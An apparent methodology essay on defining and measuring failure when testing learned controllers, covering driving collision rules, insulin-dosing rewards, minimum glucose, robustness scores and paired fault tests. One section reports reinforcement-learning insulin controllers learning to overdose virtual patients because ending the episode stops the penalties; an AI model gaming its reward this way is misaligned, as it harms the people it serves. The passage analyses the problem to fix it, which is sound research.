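In driving, the obvious failure is a collision. Uesato and colleagues counted any contact between a simulated car and a wall as a failure, which works on an empty track. In traffic, another vehicle can hit a correctly driven car, so many studies report only at-fault collisions.

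Driving benchmarks and simulators differ in when they consider the tested car at fault for a collision. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, follows the rules of an earlier one, nuPlan. The tested car is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle or drives into one ahead, but not if it was standing still or was hit from behind. In a side collision, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. It counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 meters. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist is always its fault. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes a simpler rule, used in the driving simulator AlpaSim, under which the tested car is at fault in every front or side collision. If another vehicle swerves into the side of a tested car that is keeping to its lane, the tested car is at fault under AlpaSim's rule but not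 under the nuPlan-style rule.

Whether an experiment counts all collisions or only at-fault collisions can change what it appears to show. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four learned driving systems through 656 pairs of episodes. In one episode of each pair, the surrounding vehicles replayed recorded movements, and in the other they reacted to the tested car. Reactive traffic cut the number of episodes with collisions that were not the tested car's fault from 195 to 9. Nearly all the collisions it eliminated were rear-end collisions in which the tested car had left its recorded path and a replayed vehicle drove into it without reacting. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139. According to the abstract, this means that replay undercounts them, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the increase could be due to chance. A count of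 all collisions would have suggested that the systems drove far more safely in reactive traffic, when most of the difference came from how the other vehicles were simulated.

Collisions that are not the controller's fault also matter. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an automatic brake to a learned driving system. In the first set of runs over 150 scenes, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 35 to 12, while the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Under the simulator's rule, the car behind is at fault in these collisions, but Hiratsuka and colleagues say abrupt braking is a real hazard.

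Counting only at-fault collisions is especially misleading in tests of sensor faults, because it can miss crashes that the faults cause. Suppose a faulty camera or radar reports an obstacle on an empty road. The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind runs into it. The at-fault count stays at zero, even though the sensor fault caused the crash. A sensor-fault test should therefore report both at-fault collisions and all collisions.

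Blame for a crash can also depend on whether it was preventable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each collision with a reference driver model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. If the reference driver avoids the crash by adjusting its speed, the crash was preventable. If it doesn't, the crash may still have been preventable, because a driver who also steered might have avoided it. For sensor faults, the fault-free run from the same starting point can serve as the reference.

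Aviation has more than one threshold for failure. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners en route at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Studies of collision avoidance usually count a near mid-air collision only when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The horizontal distances differ by a factor of about 60, so counting losses of separation can give a very different failure rate from counting near collisions on the same flights.

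### When disaster earns a better score

The definition of failure often also determines when a training episode ends, because the simulator stops as soon as the failure occurs. If every step brings a negative reward, a controller can get a higher total by failing early.

Fox and colleagues rewarded their controllers with the negative of the risk score, which is never above zero. A ten-day rollout has 2,880 steps. At an average risk of 6.5 per step, close to what RL-Scratch achieved, the total is −18,720. Now suppose a controller overdoses the patient at the start, so that glucose falls by 5 mg/dL per step from 140 to the training cutoff of 10. The fall takes 26 steps, and the risk scores along the way add up to about 1,720:

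```
ten days of good control:     2,880 × (−6.5)     = −18,720
fatal overdose at the start:  sum over 26 steps  =  −1,720
with a penalty of 100,000:    −1,720 − 100,000   = −101,720
```

Without the penalty, killing the patient scores better by 17,000 points.

Discounting later rewards weakens this effect. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, good control scores better than the overdose, with a total penalty of about 650 compared with 1,380. But the overdose still scores better if the average risk under continued treatment would exceed about 14, as it may early in training. The incentive is also strong once a patient is in danger. From 20 mg/dL, falling to 10 at the same speed adds a penalty of about 680, while climbing back to 140 adds about 830, before counting any later steps.

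In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, controllers trained on a negative risk score learned to inject more insulin because this ended the episode and stopped the penalties. To discourage this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. In a comparison on six virtual patients, this added penalty reduced the catastrophic failure rate from 4.2% to 0.2%.

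The 2022 study objects that the size of such a penalty is one more setting to tune and has to suit the expected length of the episode. This is correct without discounting. At a risk of 6.5 per step, a patient who lives for more than about 54 days accumulates a higher total than one who dies at the start and incurs a penalty of 100,000. Discounting limits the total. Within the permitted range, the risk score never exceeds about 402, its value at 10 mg/dL, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total is at most 402 / (1 − 0.99), or 40,200, which is less than the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, which the 2022 study used, the limit would be 402,000 and the same penalty could be too small.

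Positive rewards are another way to avoid the problem. The 2022 study gives one point for each step between 70 and 180 mg/dL, nothing for other survivable values, and a small termination penalty of −100 outside the range of 10 to 1,000. Ending the episode then forfeits future points. When adapting a trained controller to a new patient, Fox and colleagues dropped their termination penalty and added 100 to every reward. The sum is positive only between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so rewards are still negative when a patient's glucose is very low. The controllers had no failures before this adaptation, a failure rate of 0.5% after five rounds, and 0.22% at the end. The team suspects overly aggressive dosing. The missing penalty may also have contributed, but no experiment separated the two.

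The same problem occurs outside insulin control. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that early termination created a false optimum in a pendulum-balancing task, and it recommends either a termination penalty or a bonus for every step survived. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a simple test with three states. The program can move between two of them until time runs out or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending early does well on the second version and badly on the first, whatever it has learned.

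### Failed rollouts in the other averages

A rollout that ends in failure has no data for the remaining time, which can make a bad controller look good. In its early trials, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* stopped every run in which glucose left the range of 70 to 350 mg/dL. For one virtual child, runs with one controller lasted 36 minutes on average and spent 92% of that time in the healthy range. Another controller kept the same child within the limits for almost four hours but scored only 55%. The first controller scored higher because glucose was in range for 11 of 12 three-minute steps and then fell below 70, which ended the run. If the rest of the day counted as out of range, the scores would be about 2% and 9%, and the ranking would reverse.

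The team widened the limits to 10 and 1,000 for the final evaluation, but a milder version of the problem remained. A standard mealtime dosing rule gave reasonable glucose figures for children, but its runs lasted on average only 78% of the planned ten days.

In *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested controllers on a simulated system of four connected tanks, with disturbances and an inaccurate model. One designed controller broke the safety limits in 82.6% of trials, while a neural network did so in 1.3%. The designed controller still had the lower average cost up to the point of failure, 216.8 against 238.9. Adding a penalty for breaking the limits reversed the ranking, raising the costs to 713.4 and 241.5. Lu and colleagues report the failure rate and both costs side by side, so readers can see how much the comparison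 depends on the penalty.

In a fault test, an average that stops at failure makes the most severe faults look mild, because they leave the least time for bad readings to accumulate. If the state is still survivable, the tester can continue the simulation. Otherwise, the median is a convenient summary because the tester can rank failed rollouts below all others without assigning them a number. If fewer than half of the rollouts fail, the median is the same for any value that ranks them last.

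The tester also has to record why each episode ended. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), an episode ends if the controller loses the plasma, lets it touch the wall, or lets the plasma current stray more than 50 kiloamperes from its target. An episode also ends, without a penalty, when it reaches the limit of 1,200 steps. Counting every ending as a failure would put a lost plasma in the same category as poor tracking and complete success.

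### Is yes or no enough?

The main advantage of a binary indicator is that it counts a catastrophic failure however well the controller performs the rest of the time. Twenty minutes at 5 mg/dL would probably be fatal, but would add only 0.93 (4 × 670 / 2,880) to a ten-day average risk. A patient's average of 6.5 would rise to about 7.4, still better than the median of 8.86 for PID, the standard designed controller.

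Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to be greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should then keep its car off the road if the probability of failure exceeds one in 100 million per mile. To apply this rule, it must define an accident clearly, but it doesn't need to score comfort or speed.

A pass/fail threshold discards information about severity and near misses. With a threshold of 5 mg/dL, a low of 5.1 counts the same as a perfect day, and a low of 4.9 counts the same as a low of 1. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) notes that two driving systems can have identical collision rates although one taps bumpers in parking lots and the other crashes at speed, so it also reports the change in the car's velocity at impact. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in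 Clutter* (2024) includes severity in training by scaling a drone's penalty for a terminal event with the square of its speed, so the penalty for a crash at 6 meters per second is nine times the penalty at 2. Near misses can be captured in other ways, for example by reporting the minimum value that each rollout reached.

A more fundamental objection is that simulated patients don't treat their own low glucose. Real people who feel their glucose falling eat sugar. Fox and colleagues left this out of their simulation, and they call catastrophic failures serious but manageable because real patients can respond this way. Kwon and colleagues include a safety layer that blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL.

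This objection is weaker when the sensor is faulty. If the rescue depends on a sensor that reads 60 mg/dL too high, the reading drops below 60 only when true glucose is below zero, so the sensor never triggers the rescue. The patient may still notice symptoms, but not necessarily while asleep. The amount of carbohydrate may also be too small. In the virtual adult from the earlier dosing example, 15 grams of carbohydrate offset about 1.5 units of insulin, while a sensor stuck at 200 leads the simple dosing rule to give about 20 units in an hour. It is best to run each fault condition with and without rescue, report both failure rates, and state whether the sensor reading or true glucose triggers the rescue.

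### Severity levels

Much of the lost information returns if the tester uses several thresholds instead of one. For insulin, the published limits already form a scale:

| Level | True glucose (mg/dL) | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 70 or above 180 | edge of the healthy range |
| 2 | below 54 | severe hypoglycemia |
| 3 | below 40 or above 600 | failure in Timms and colleagues |
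| 4 | below 10 or above 1,000 | training penalty in Fox and colleagues |
| 5 | below 5 | test failure in Fox and colleagues |

Let S be the highest level that a rollout reaches, or 0 if glucose stays in the healthy range. The failure rate at level k is the share of rollouts in which S is at least k. Each level is still a yes-or-no count, so nothing can offset a disaster. On this scale, the 37% of hazardous runs in *KnowSafe* is not comparable to the 0.07% for RL-Scratch, because the first is a level 1 rate and the second is a level 5 rate.

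Merging the levels into one weighted score brings back the trade-offs that the binary indicator prevents. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) scores a driving scene 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person, 0.5 for a single collision with an object and 1 otherwise. When these scores are averaged over many scenes, hitting a traffic cone in two scenes lowers the average as much as hitting a pedestrian in one. Reporting a separate rate for each level avoids this problem. It also shows the effect of a moderate sensor fault, which may move many rollouts from level 1 to level 2 without moving any to level 5.

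## What do minimum values show that averages hide?

The lowest true glucose a patient reached determines where a rollout falls on the low side of this severity scale. A rollout with a low of 35 mg/dL crossed the limits at 70, 54 and 40 but not those at 10 and 5. If studies published the low for every rollout, readers could calculate the low-glucose failure rate under any published definition and compare the results.

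### The lowest point of a rollout

Let q be a safety quantity for which larger values are safer, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft. The minimum-value measure of a rollout is the lowest value that q takes from start to end:

```
m = min over t from 0 to T of q( x(t) )
```

For dangers at the high end, such as high glucose, testers use the maximum instead.

The following table gives the true glucose of two invented patients, in mg/dL, once an hour for eight hours.

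| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Patient B | 150 | 150 | 140 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 140 | 160 | 120 | 40 |

Both patients have a mean of 120, but patient B has severe hypoglycemia in the fifth hour. The risk score distinguishes them over these eight hours, at 1.1 for patient A and 13.4 for patient B. But a ten-day rollout contains 30 such periods, and if patient B spends the other 29 at a steady 120, the ten-day averages are 1.1 and 1.5. Both averages are better than the median of any method in the 2020 comparison, including the oracle, even though patient B's minimum is still 40.

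The minimum has to be computed from the true state rather than from sensor readings, because it depends on a single moment. Suppose true glucose stays at 100 all day and the sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the day's 288 readings will typically be about 71, so a safe day looks like a near miss. In a dangerous rollout where true glucose falls below 40, the measured minimum is too high, because the simulated monitor never reports less than 40.

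### Signed margins and temporal logic

Subtracting the safety limit from the minimum gives a signed margin. With a limit of 70 mg/dL, patient A has a margin of +50 and patient B a margin of −30. A positive margin means the rollout stayed on the safe side, and a negative one shows how far it went past the limit. If there are two limits, the margin at each moment is the distance to the nearer one, with a negative sign outside the safe range. For the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, a glucose level of 170 has a margin of 10 and a level of 60 has a margin of −10.

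Signal temporal logic extends this idea to requirements with deadlines. It is a formal language for stating what a signal, such as a glucose trace, has to do over time. Its robustness score, written ρ, measures how comfortably a signal meets a requirement or how badly it breaks it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the rules for computing it, which for glucose g and a limit L become:

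```
ρ(g is at least L)            = g(t) − L
ρ(not A)                      = −ρ(A)
ρ(A and B)                    = min( ρ(A), ρ(B) )
ρ(eventually A, from a to b)  = max of ρ(A) over times from a to b
ρ(always A, from a to b)      = min of ρ(A) over times from a to b
```

The score for "always above the threshold" is therefore the smallest margin of the whole rollout:

```
ρ(always g at least L) = min over t of [ g(t) − L ]
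```

Tumova and colleagues illustrate the sign of the score with a robot that has to stay within range of a wifi router. A path that leaves the range has a negative score, and the point farthest from the router determines how negative the score is.

The same rules can score a recovery requirement, such as that whenever glucose is below 70, it must return to 70 or above within an hour. At each time, the rules take the highest margin over the next hour, and the score is the lowest of these values. Patient B's worst time is the fifth hour, when glucose is 40 and then rises to 80 an hour later, so the score is 80 − 70, or +10. Patient B meets the recovery requirement with 10 mg/dL to spare but fails "always above 70" by 30. A tester could use such a requirement to check whether a controller returns the system to safety soon enough after a fault ends.

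*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive score guarantees that the signal meets the requirement, and a negative score guarantees that it does not. The size of the score does not depend on duration, so five minutes at 40 mg/dL scores the same as three hours at 40. The paper proposes a score based on averages instead of the minimum, and others have suggested similar variants. These scores use more of the signal but bring back some of the averaging that the minimum avoids. For glucose, it is simpler to report the minimum and the time spent below the limit.

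*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) treats robustness as the size of the disturbance that a signal can tolerate. If a safe glucose trace never comes closer than 15 mg/dL to the limit, any other trace that stays within 15 mg/dL of that trace at every moment is also safe. The paper sketches six possible paths for a delivery robot that has to avoid certain areas. One path breaks the requirement. A failure count would treat the other five alike, even though one barely meets the requirement and four meet it comfortably.

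This tolerance applies to the patient's glucose, so a margin of 15 mg/dL doesn't mean the controller can tolerate a sensor error of 15 mg/dL. The control loop can amplify a sensor error, as it does when the sensor is stuck.

### Separation, time to collision and the glucose grid

In air traffic, the usual minimum-value measure is minimum separation, the shortest distance between aircraft during a rollout. A simulator that records positions once a second can miss the closest point. Two drones flying in opposite directions at 20 meters per second each move 40 meters relative to one another between records, so the record nearest their closest point can be off by up to 20 meters of relative travel. If they pass 99 meters apart, the recorded minimum could be 101 meters, and a tester checking against a 100-meter limit would miss the breach.

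Driving researchers often use time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. For a car following another in the same lane, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A 6-meter gap shrinking at 6 meters per second gives one second, while a 3-meter gap shrinking at half a meter per second gives six, so the moment of least distance is not always the most urgent. Time to collision is infinite when vehicles are moving apart, so an average of minimum times can be meaningless, and researchers usually report the share of rollouts that stay above a threshold.

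*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both collisions and minimum time to collision for eight learned driving systems, tested on 256 high-risk traffic scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. The systems had collisions in 26.9% to 55.7% of scenes, and their minimum time to collision stayed above one second in 40.2% to 66.7%. The two measures mostly agree, but one system, RAD, had collisions in fewer scenes than another, Senna (28.1% compared with 31.0%), and also stayed above one second in fewer scenes (61.3% compared with 63.8%). If every scene with a collision also fell below one second, RAD had near misses without a collision in about 11% of scenes and Senna in about 5%. The two systems differ by only six or seven scenes on each reported measure, so their ranking could change with another set of scenes.

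For insulin controllers, the control-variability grid plots each patient as a point, with the lowest glucose on one axis and the highest on the other. The best zone, A, contains patients who stay between about 90 and 180 mg/dL, and zones B to E mark worse control. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recount an earlier test in which a controller trained on one simulated day ran for ten days. Average time in range was 72%, slightly above their 70% goal, but glucose reached extreme levels in four cases, and the grid placed only two cases in zone B.

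Not every grid plots the true minimum. *Basal-Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes (T1D) Patients Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jaloli and Cescon, 2023) plots a lower 95% bound for each patient. If this bound leaves out the lowest 2.5% of readings, as is common, a patient could spend four hours of a week below the plotted value. The bound is useful with real monitors because they produce false lows, but in a simulator, where the true state is available, it only hides the readings that matter most.

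### Four summaries of many minima

A test with 100 rollouts produces 100 minima, and taking their average can hide the danger again. Jaloli and Cescon compared a learned insulin adviser with conventional therapy in ten virtual patients who took daily injections. With regular meals, the results over one week were as follows (mean ± standard deviation across patients):

| | Conventional therapy | Learned adviser |
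|---|---|---|
| Lowest glucose of the week (mg/dL) | 94.0 ± 42.1 | 65.9 ± 16.4 |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (%) | 9.7 ± 24.8 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

Patients on conventional therapy spent almost 50 times as long in severe hypoglycemia as those using the adviser, even though their average low looked much safer. With ten patients, a mean of 9.7% and a standard deviation of 24.8% are possible only if at least one patient spent about two thirds of the week below 54. Other patients' high minimums offset this patient's low in the average. With the adviser, the typical patient dipped slightly below 70 for a short time. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the table is weak evidence about which treatment is better, but it does show how an average of minimums can mislead.

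There are three common alternatives to the average. With the N minima sorted from lowest to highest and k equal to 5% of N, the four summaries are:

```
sorted minima:         m(1) ≤ m(2) ≤ ... ≤ m(N)
average minimum:       [ m(1) + ... + m(N) ] / N
5th percentile:        m(k)
mean of the worst 5%:  [ m(1) + ... + m(k) ] / k
single worst:          m(1)
```

Finance and engineering papers call the percentile "value at risk" and the mean of the worst few percent "conditional value at risk". They usually define both for losses, where high values are bad, so the sign has to be reversed for minima.

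Suppose one controller produces a low of 85 mg/dL in 95 of 100 rollouts, 50 mg/dL in four, and 10 mg/dL in one. A second controller produces a low of 72 mg/dL in all 100.

| Summary (mg/dL) | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum | 82.9 | 72 |
| 5th percentile | 50 | 72 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 42 | 72 |
| Single worst | 10 | 72 |

The average is the only one of the four measures that favors the first controller, and also the most precise. Its standard error is about 1 mg/dL after 100 rollouts and shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. More rollouts would therefore make the tester more confident in a measure that ranks the controllers in the wrong order.

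The 5th percentile also stabilizes as rollouts accumulate, but it can change sharply when there are few. If one of the first controller's lows of 50 had been 85, its 5th percentile would have risen from 50 to 85. The percentile doesn't measure how far the worst cases fall below it, so it would still be 50 if the low of 10 had been 45.

The mean of the worst 5% reacts to both changes and moves more smoothly. Replacing a low of 50 with 85 raises it from 42 to 49, and so does replacing the low of 10 with 45. Its weakness is that it uses little of the data. With 100 rollouts it averages five values, and with 20 it is the single worst value.

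*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows how to bound the average, a percentile, and the mean of the worst few percent from a finite number of rollouts, whatever the shape of the distribution. All but the percentile bound require a known limit on the values, because without one, a single unseen extreme value could shift the average or the mean of the worst few percent by any amount. This requirement is not an obstacle for glucose, which cannot fall below zero.

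Lindemann and colleagues apply the percentile and the tail mean to robustness scores. They ran four neural-network lane-keeping controllers through a double left turn in the driving simulator CARLA and estimated how likely and how severe a lack of robustness was for each of five requirements. They used these estimates to choose the least risky controller.

The single worst value behaves differently from the other three because it can only get worse as rollouts accumulate. Even so, it supports a useful statement about future rollouts. If more than a share ε of all possible rollouts went below some value, the chance that N independent rollouts all stayed at or above it would be less than (1 − ε)^N. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (2023) uses this reasoning for the lowest cost among randomly sampled decisions. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical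 System Verification* (2022) turns it into a number of rollouts for a desired confidence γ:

```
N ≥ log(1 − γ) / log(1 − ε)

γ = 95%, ε = 5%:     N = 59
γ = 95%, ε = 1%:     N = 299
γ = 95%, ε = 0.1%:   N = 2,995
```

After 299 rollouts, a tester can thus be 95% confident that at most 1% of future rollouts will go lower than the worst one so far. The same number applies to any controller, whether it runs a thermostat or a humanoid robot. The formula does not indicate how much lower those rollouts will go. Because more rollouts and longer rollouts both give a controller more chances to go low, the worst values of two controllers are comparable only if both had the same number of rollouts of the same length.

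### Drones with false positions

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) reports both near-collisions and average minimum separation in simulated drone traffic, but the average gives little indication of the near-collisions. Each rollout simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing and merging routes. Every second, a learned controller commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The controller was trained with accurate satellite positions but tested with inaccurate ones.

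The size of the error depended on a number R between 0 and 1. At R = 0, the controller received the true positions. At R = 1, each reported coordinate could be off by up to 60 meters and each speed by up to 2 meters per second, and an adversary chose the errors that best hid the danger. Two drones 80 meters apart could appear to be 200 meters apart if their reported positions were each off by 60 meters in opposite directions.

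The team tried two ways to protect the drones. Both first identified the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. The first, action filtering, checked the controller's command against a hand-written safety condition in that situation and replaced any command that failed. The second, observation filtering, passed that situation to the controller as if it were the real one and let the controller respond.

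Action filtering brought almost no improvement. Its safety condition used a signed margin that combined distance with closing speed:

```
h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed
```

For two drones 150 meters apart and closing at 30 meters per second, the margin h is +8,000 when α is 1 second and −10,000 when α is 5 seconds. The true separation is 50 meters above the limit in both cases. The margin can serve as an early warning, but a tester who scored its minimum would count breaches that never happened. The choice of α also affected the filter itself, and with α at 20 seconds the drones did worse than with no filter.

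Observation filtering worked much better. Zongo and Wei ran 100 rollouts for each setting and counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 meters of each other. With the filter set to assume R = 0.7, the numbers of near-collisions per rollout were:

| Degradation R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
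| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Reported average | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The six rows average 0.27 and 0.035, so the reported averages presumably cover all 21 levels of R the team tested. Average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 meters.

Both of these distances are far above the 100-meter limit, even though drones breached it with and without the filter. The unfiltered drones' average would be 250 meters even if 24 of 100 rollouts had a minimum of 90 meters and the other 76 had one of about 300, yet someone who saw only that average would probably conclude that the drones kept well apart. The study doesn't make clear whether it averages the closest approach of each rollout or the closest approaches of all pairs of drones. An average over pairs would hide even more, since most pairs never come near each other. The 5th percentile of the rollouts' minima would have revealed the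 breaches, because it falls below 100 meters once five of 100 rollouts contain one.

The row for R = 0 matters because satellite positioning works properly much of the time. Without degradation, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per rollout with the filter, which is 2 events against 8 with 100 rollouts per setting. This difference could be due to chance. If the filter made no difference and the events were independent, each of the ten would be equally likely to occur with or without the filter, and a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. By the same calculation, a split at least as uneven as the 19 to 2 at R = 0.25 would occur about twice in 10,000 cases.

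There is some evidence that the increase at R = 0 is real. A filter that assumed even stronger degradation also raised near-collisions when positions were accurate, which Zongo and Wei attribute to false alarms. The filter makes traffic look closer than it is, so drones slow down for safe encounters. If the same rates held over four times as many rollouts, there would be 8 events against 32, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

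If the increase is real, the study's 90% reduction depends on how often positions are degraded. The average weights each level of R equally, so accurate positioning makes up only 1/21 of it. If a drone service instead had either accurate positions or a degradation of 0.25, the filter would prevent 0.17 near-collisions per degraded rollout and add 0.06 per normal one, so it would reduce the total only if more than about 26% of rollouts were degraded. Switching the filter on only when a drone detects poor reception could avoid the added near-collisions, if the detection works.

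### Choosing a controller by its lowest glucose

Minimum values are also useful before the final test. A learned controller changes throughout training, and a late version can be much worse than an earlier one, so the developer has to choose which version to keep. Fox and colleagues ran each version on ten simulated days of validation data, which they kept separate from the training and test data. They compared three rules for choosing a version:

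| Version chosen | Test rollouts with catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| the last one | almost half |
| the one with the lowest average risk in validation | nearly a fifth |
| the one with the lowest average risk among those that kept glucose between 30 and 1,000 mg/dL | 0.07% |

All three selection rules were applied to the same training runs, so the failure rate fell by a factor of more than 200 without any change to the training.

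As with patient B, a ten-day average dilutes the penalty for a brief low. An hour at 20 mg/dL adds only about 0.9 to the average, so a version that averages 5.5 the rest of the time would rank ahead of one that scores 6.5 without ever going low. The minimum requirement removes the first version before the averages are compared. The study doesn't report how many of the rejected versions had such brief lows, so other instability may account for part of the difference.

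One validation run per version is still a weak test. A version that lets blood glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in half of its ten-day runs has an even chance of passing. If it had to pass ten independent runs, its chance would be about one in 1,000. Controllers adapted from another patient went through the same selection and still failed in 0.22% of test rollouts. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not minimize catastrophic failures.

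Choosing among many versions also makes the winner's validation result too optimistic, because the winner may have been lucky. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot hand that handles an egg of uncertain weight and friction. If the safety limit computed for each controller has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent limits is wrong, and a search for the best controller tends to pick the one with the wrong limit. The developer can demand stricter limits when comparing many candidates or, as Fox and colleagues did, test the chosen version on new rollouts.

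The validation runs in the 2020 study used working sensors. A version that keeps glucose above 30 mg/dL with accurate readings may let it fall much lower when the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high. Validation for a controller that has to cope with faults should therefore include fault conditions and apply the minimum requirement to each one separately, since an average over conditions could hide a fatal one. These faults should differ from those in the final test, or the selection will favor versions that happen to suit the test. The limit could also be raised to 54 mg/dL to reject any version that causes severe hypoglycemia, since a patient at 30 mg/dL is already in a medical emergency.

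## How is the harm done by a fault measured and summed up?

A patient whose glucose falls to 45 mg/dL during a sensor fault might have gone just as low with a working sensor, for example after taking too much insulin with lunch. To measure the fault's effect, the tester simulates the same days twice, with and without the fault. Both runs use the same patient, controller, meals and ordinary sensor noise, so they are identical until the fault begins, and any later difference is due to the fault. The tester can also compare two controllers this way, by simulating both with the same meals and the same fault.

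### Why pairing gives sharper answers

Simulation researchers call the shared randomness "common random numbers". Let Y₁ be an outcome with the fault, such as the lowest glucose of the rollout, and Y₀ the same outcome without it. The tester averages the difference Y₁ − Y₀ over n pairs. With σ₁ and σ₀ for the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ for the correlation between them, the variance of that average is:

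```
unrelated runs:  ( σ₁² + σ₀² ) / n
paired runs:     ( σ₁² + σ₀² − 2 × ρ × σ₁ × σ₀ ) / n
```

Suppose the lowest glucose varies from rollout to rollout with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, with or without the fault, and the correlation ρ between paired rollouts is 0.8. After 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 mg/dL, compared with 2.1 for unrelated runs. Matching that precision with unrelated runs would take five times as many. When the two standard deviations are equal, this factor is 1 / (1 − ρ).

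Pairing makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation is positive. If the correlation is zero, pairing makes no difference, and if it is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise. The correlation could be negative if one controller performs best on days with large meals and the other on days with small ones.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured these correlations in an economic simulator, where a learned government policy set taxes with or without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's goal. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a 0-to-1 index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to +0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero.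 Correlations in an insulin simulator could be very different, so a tester should measure them there.

Two runs with the same seed can still have different events. Suppose a simulator draws meals and sensor noise from one stream of random numbers, and a missing reading in one run skips a draw. Every later draw in that run then moves up by one place, so the patient eats different meals in the two runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) demonstrates the problem in a simulation of births and maternal deaths. Pairs of runs that shared only a seed were less correlated than pairs in which each event had its own matched random number. A tester can avoid the problem by using separate streams for meals, noise and faults, and can check for it by comparing the meal records of the two runs.

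### The failures a fault adds

With a yes-or-no outcome such as catastrophic failure, some pairs fail in both runs, some in neither, and some in only one. Two common measures of the fault's effect are:

```
added failures = failure rate with the fault − failure rate without it
               = (pairs failing only with the fault − pairs failing only without it) / all pairs

risk ratio     = failure rate with the fault / failure rate without it
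```

Suppose a controller fails in 40 of 1,000 rollouts with the fault and in 15 of the 1,000 paired rollouts without it. The fault raises the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 2.7. If both rollouts fail in ten of the pairs, then 30 pairs fail only with the fault and five fail only without it. A fault can prevent a failure by luck, for example when a falsely low reading stops an insulin pump shortly before the patient's glucose drops.

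The risk ratio can mislead when failures are rare. A rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10 but adds 0.9 percentage points. It harms far fewer patients than a rise from 10% to 20%, which has a ratio of 2. The ratio has no finite value if no fault-free rollout fails, as happened for PID with meals in the 2020 insulin comparison.

The gap to an oracle controller is the ordinary controller's outcome minus the oracle's on the same random events. The fault doesn't change the oracle's run, because the oracle never uses the sensor. If both controllers follow the same control rule, the gap measures how much perfect sensing would improve the outcome. For instance, if the oracle fails in 1% of the rollouts in this example, perfect sensing would remove three of the four percentage points, and the remaining one comes from the control rule or the difficulty of the task. If the control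 rules differ, the gap also includes the effect of that difference.

Testers can't tell from these figures whether a learned controller is unusually fragile, since some faults would defeat any controller. They should therefore also test a conventional controller with the same faults and the same random events. For insulin, the natural choice is PID, the usual basis of commercial systems. Fox and colleagues note that PID without safety modifications can deliver too much insulin, so testers can't assume that it would pass.

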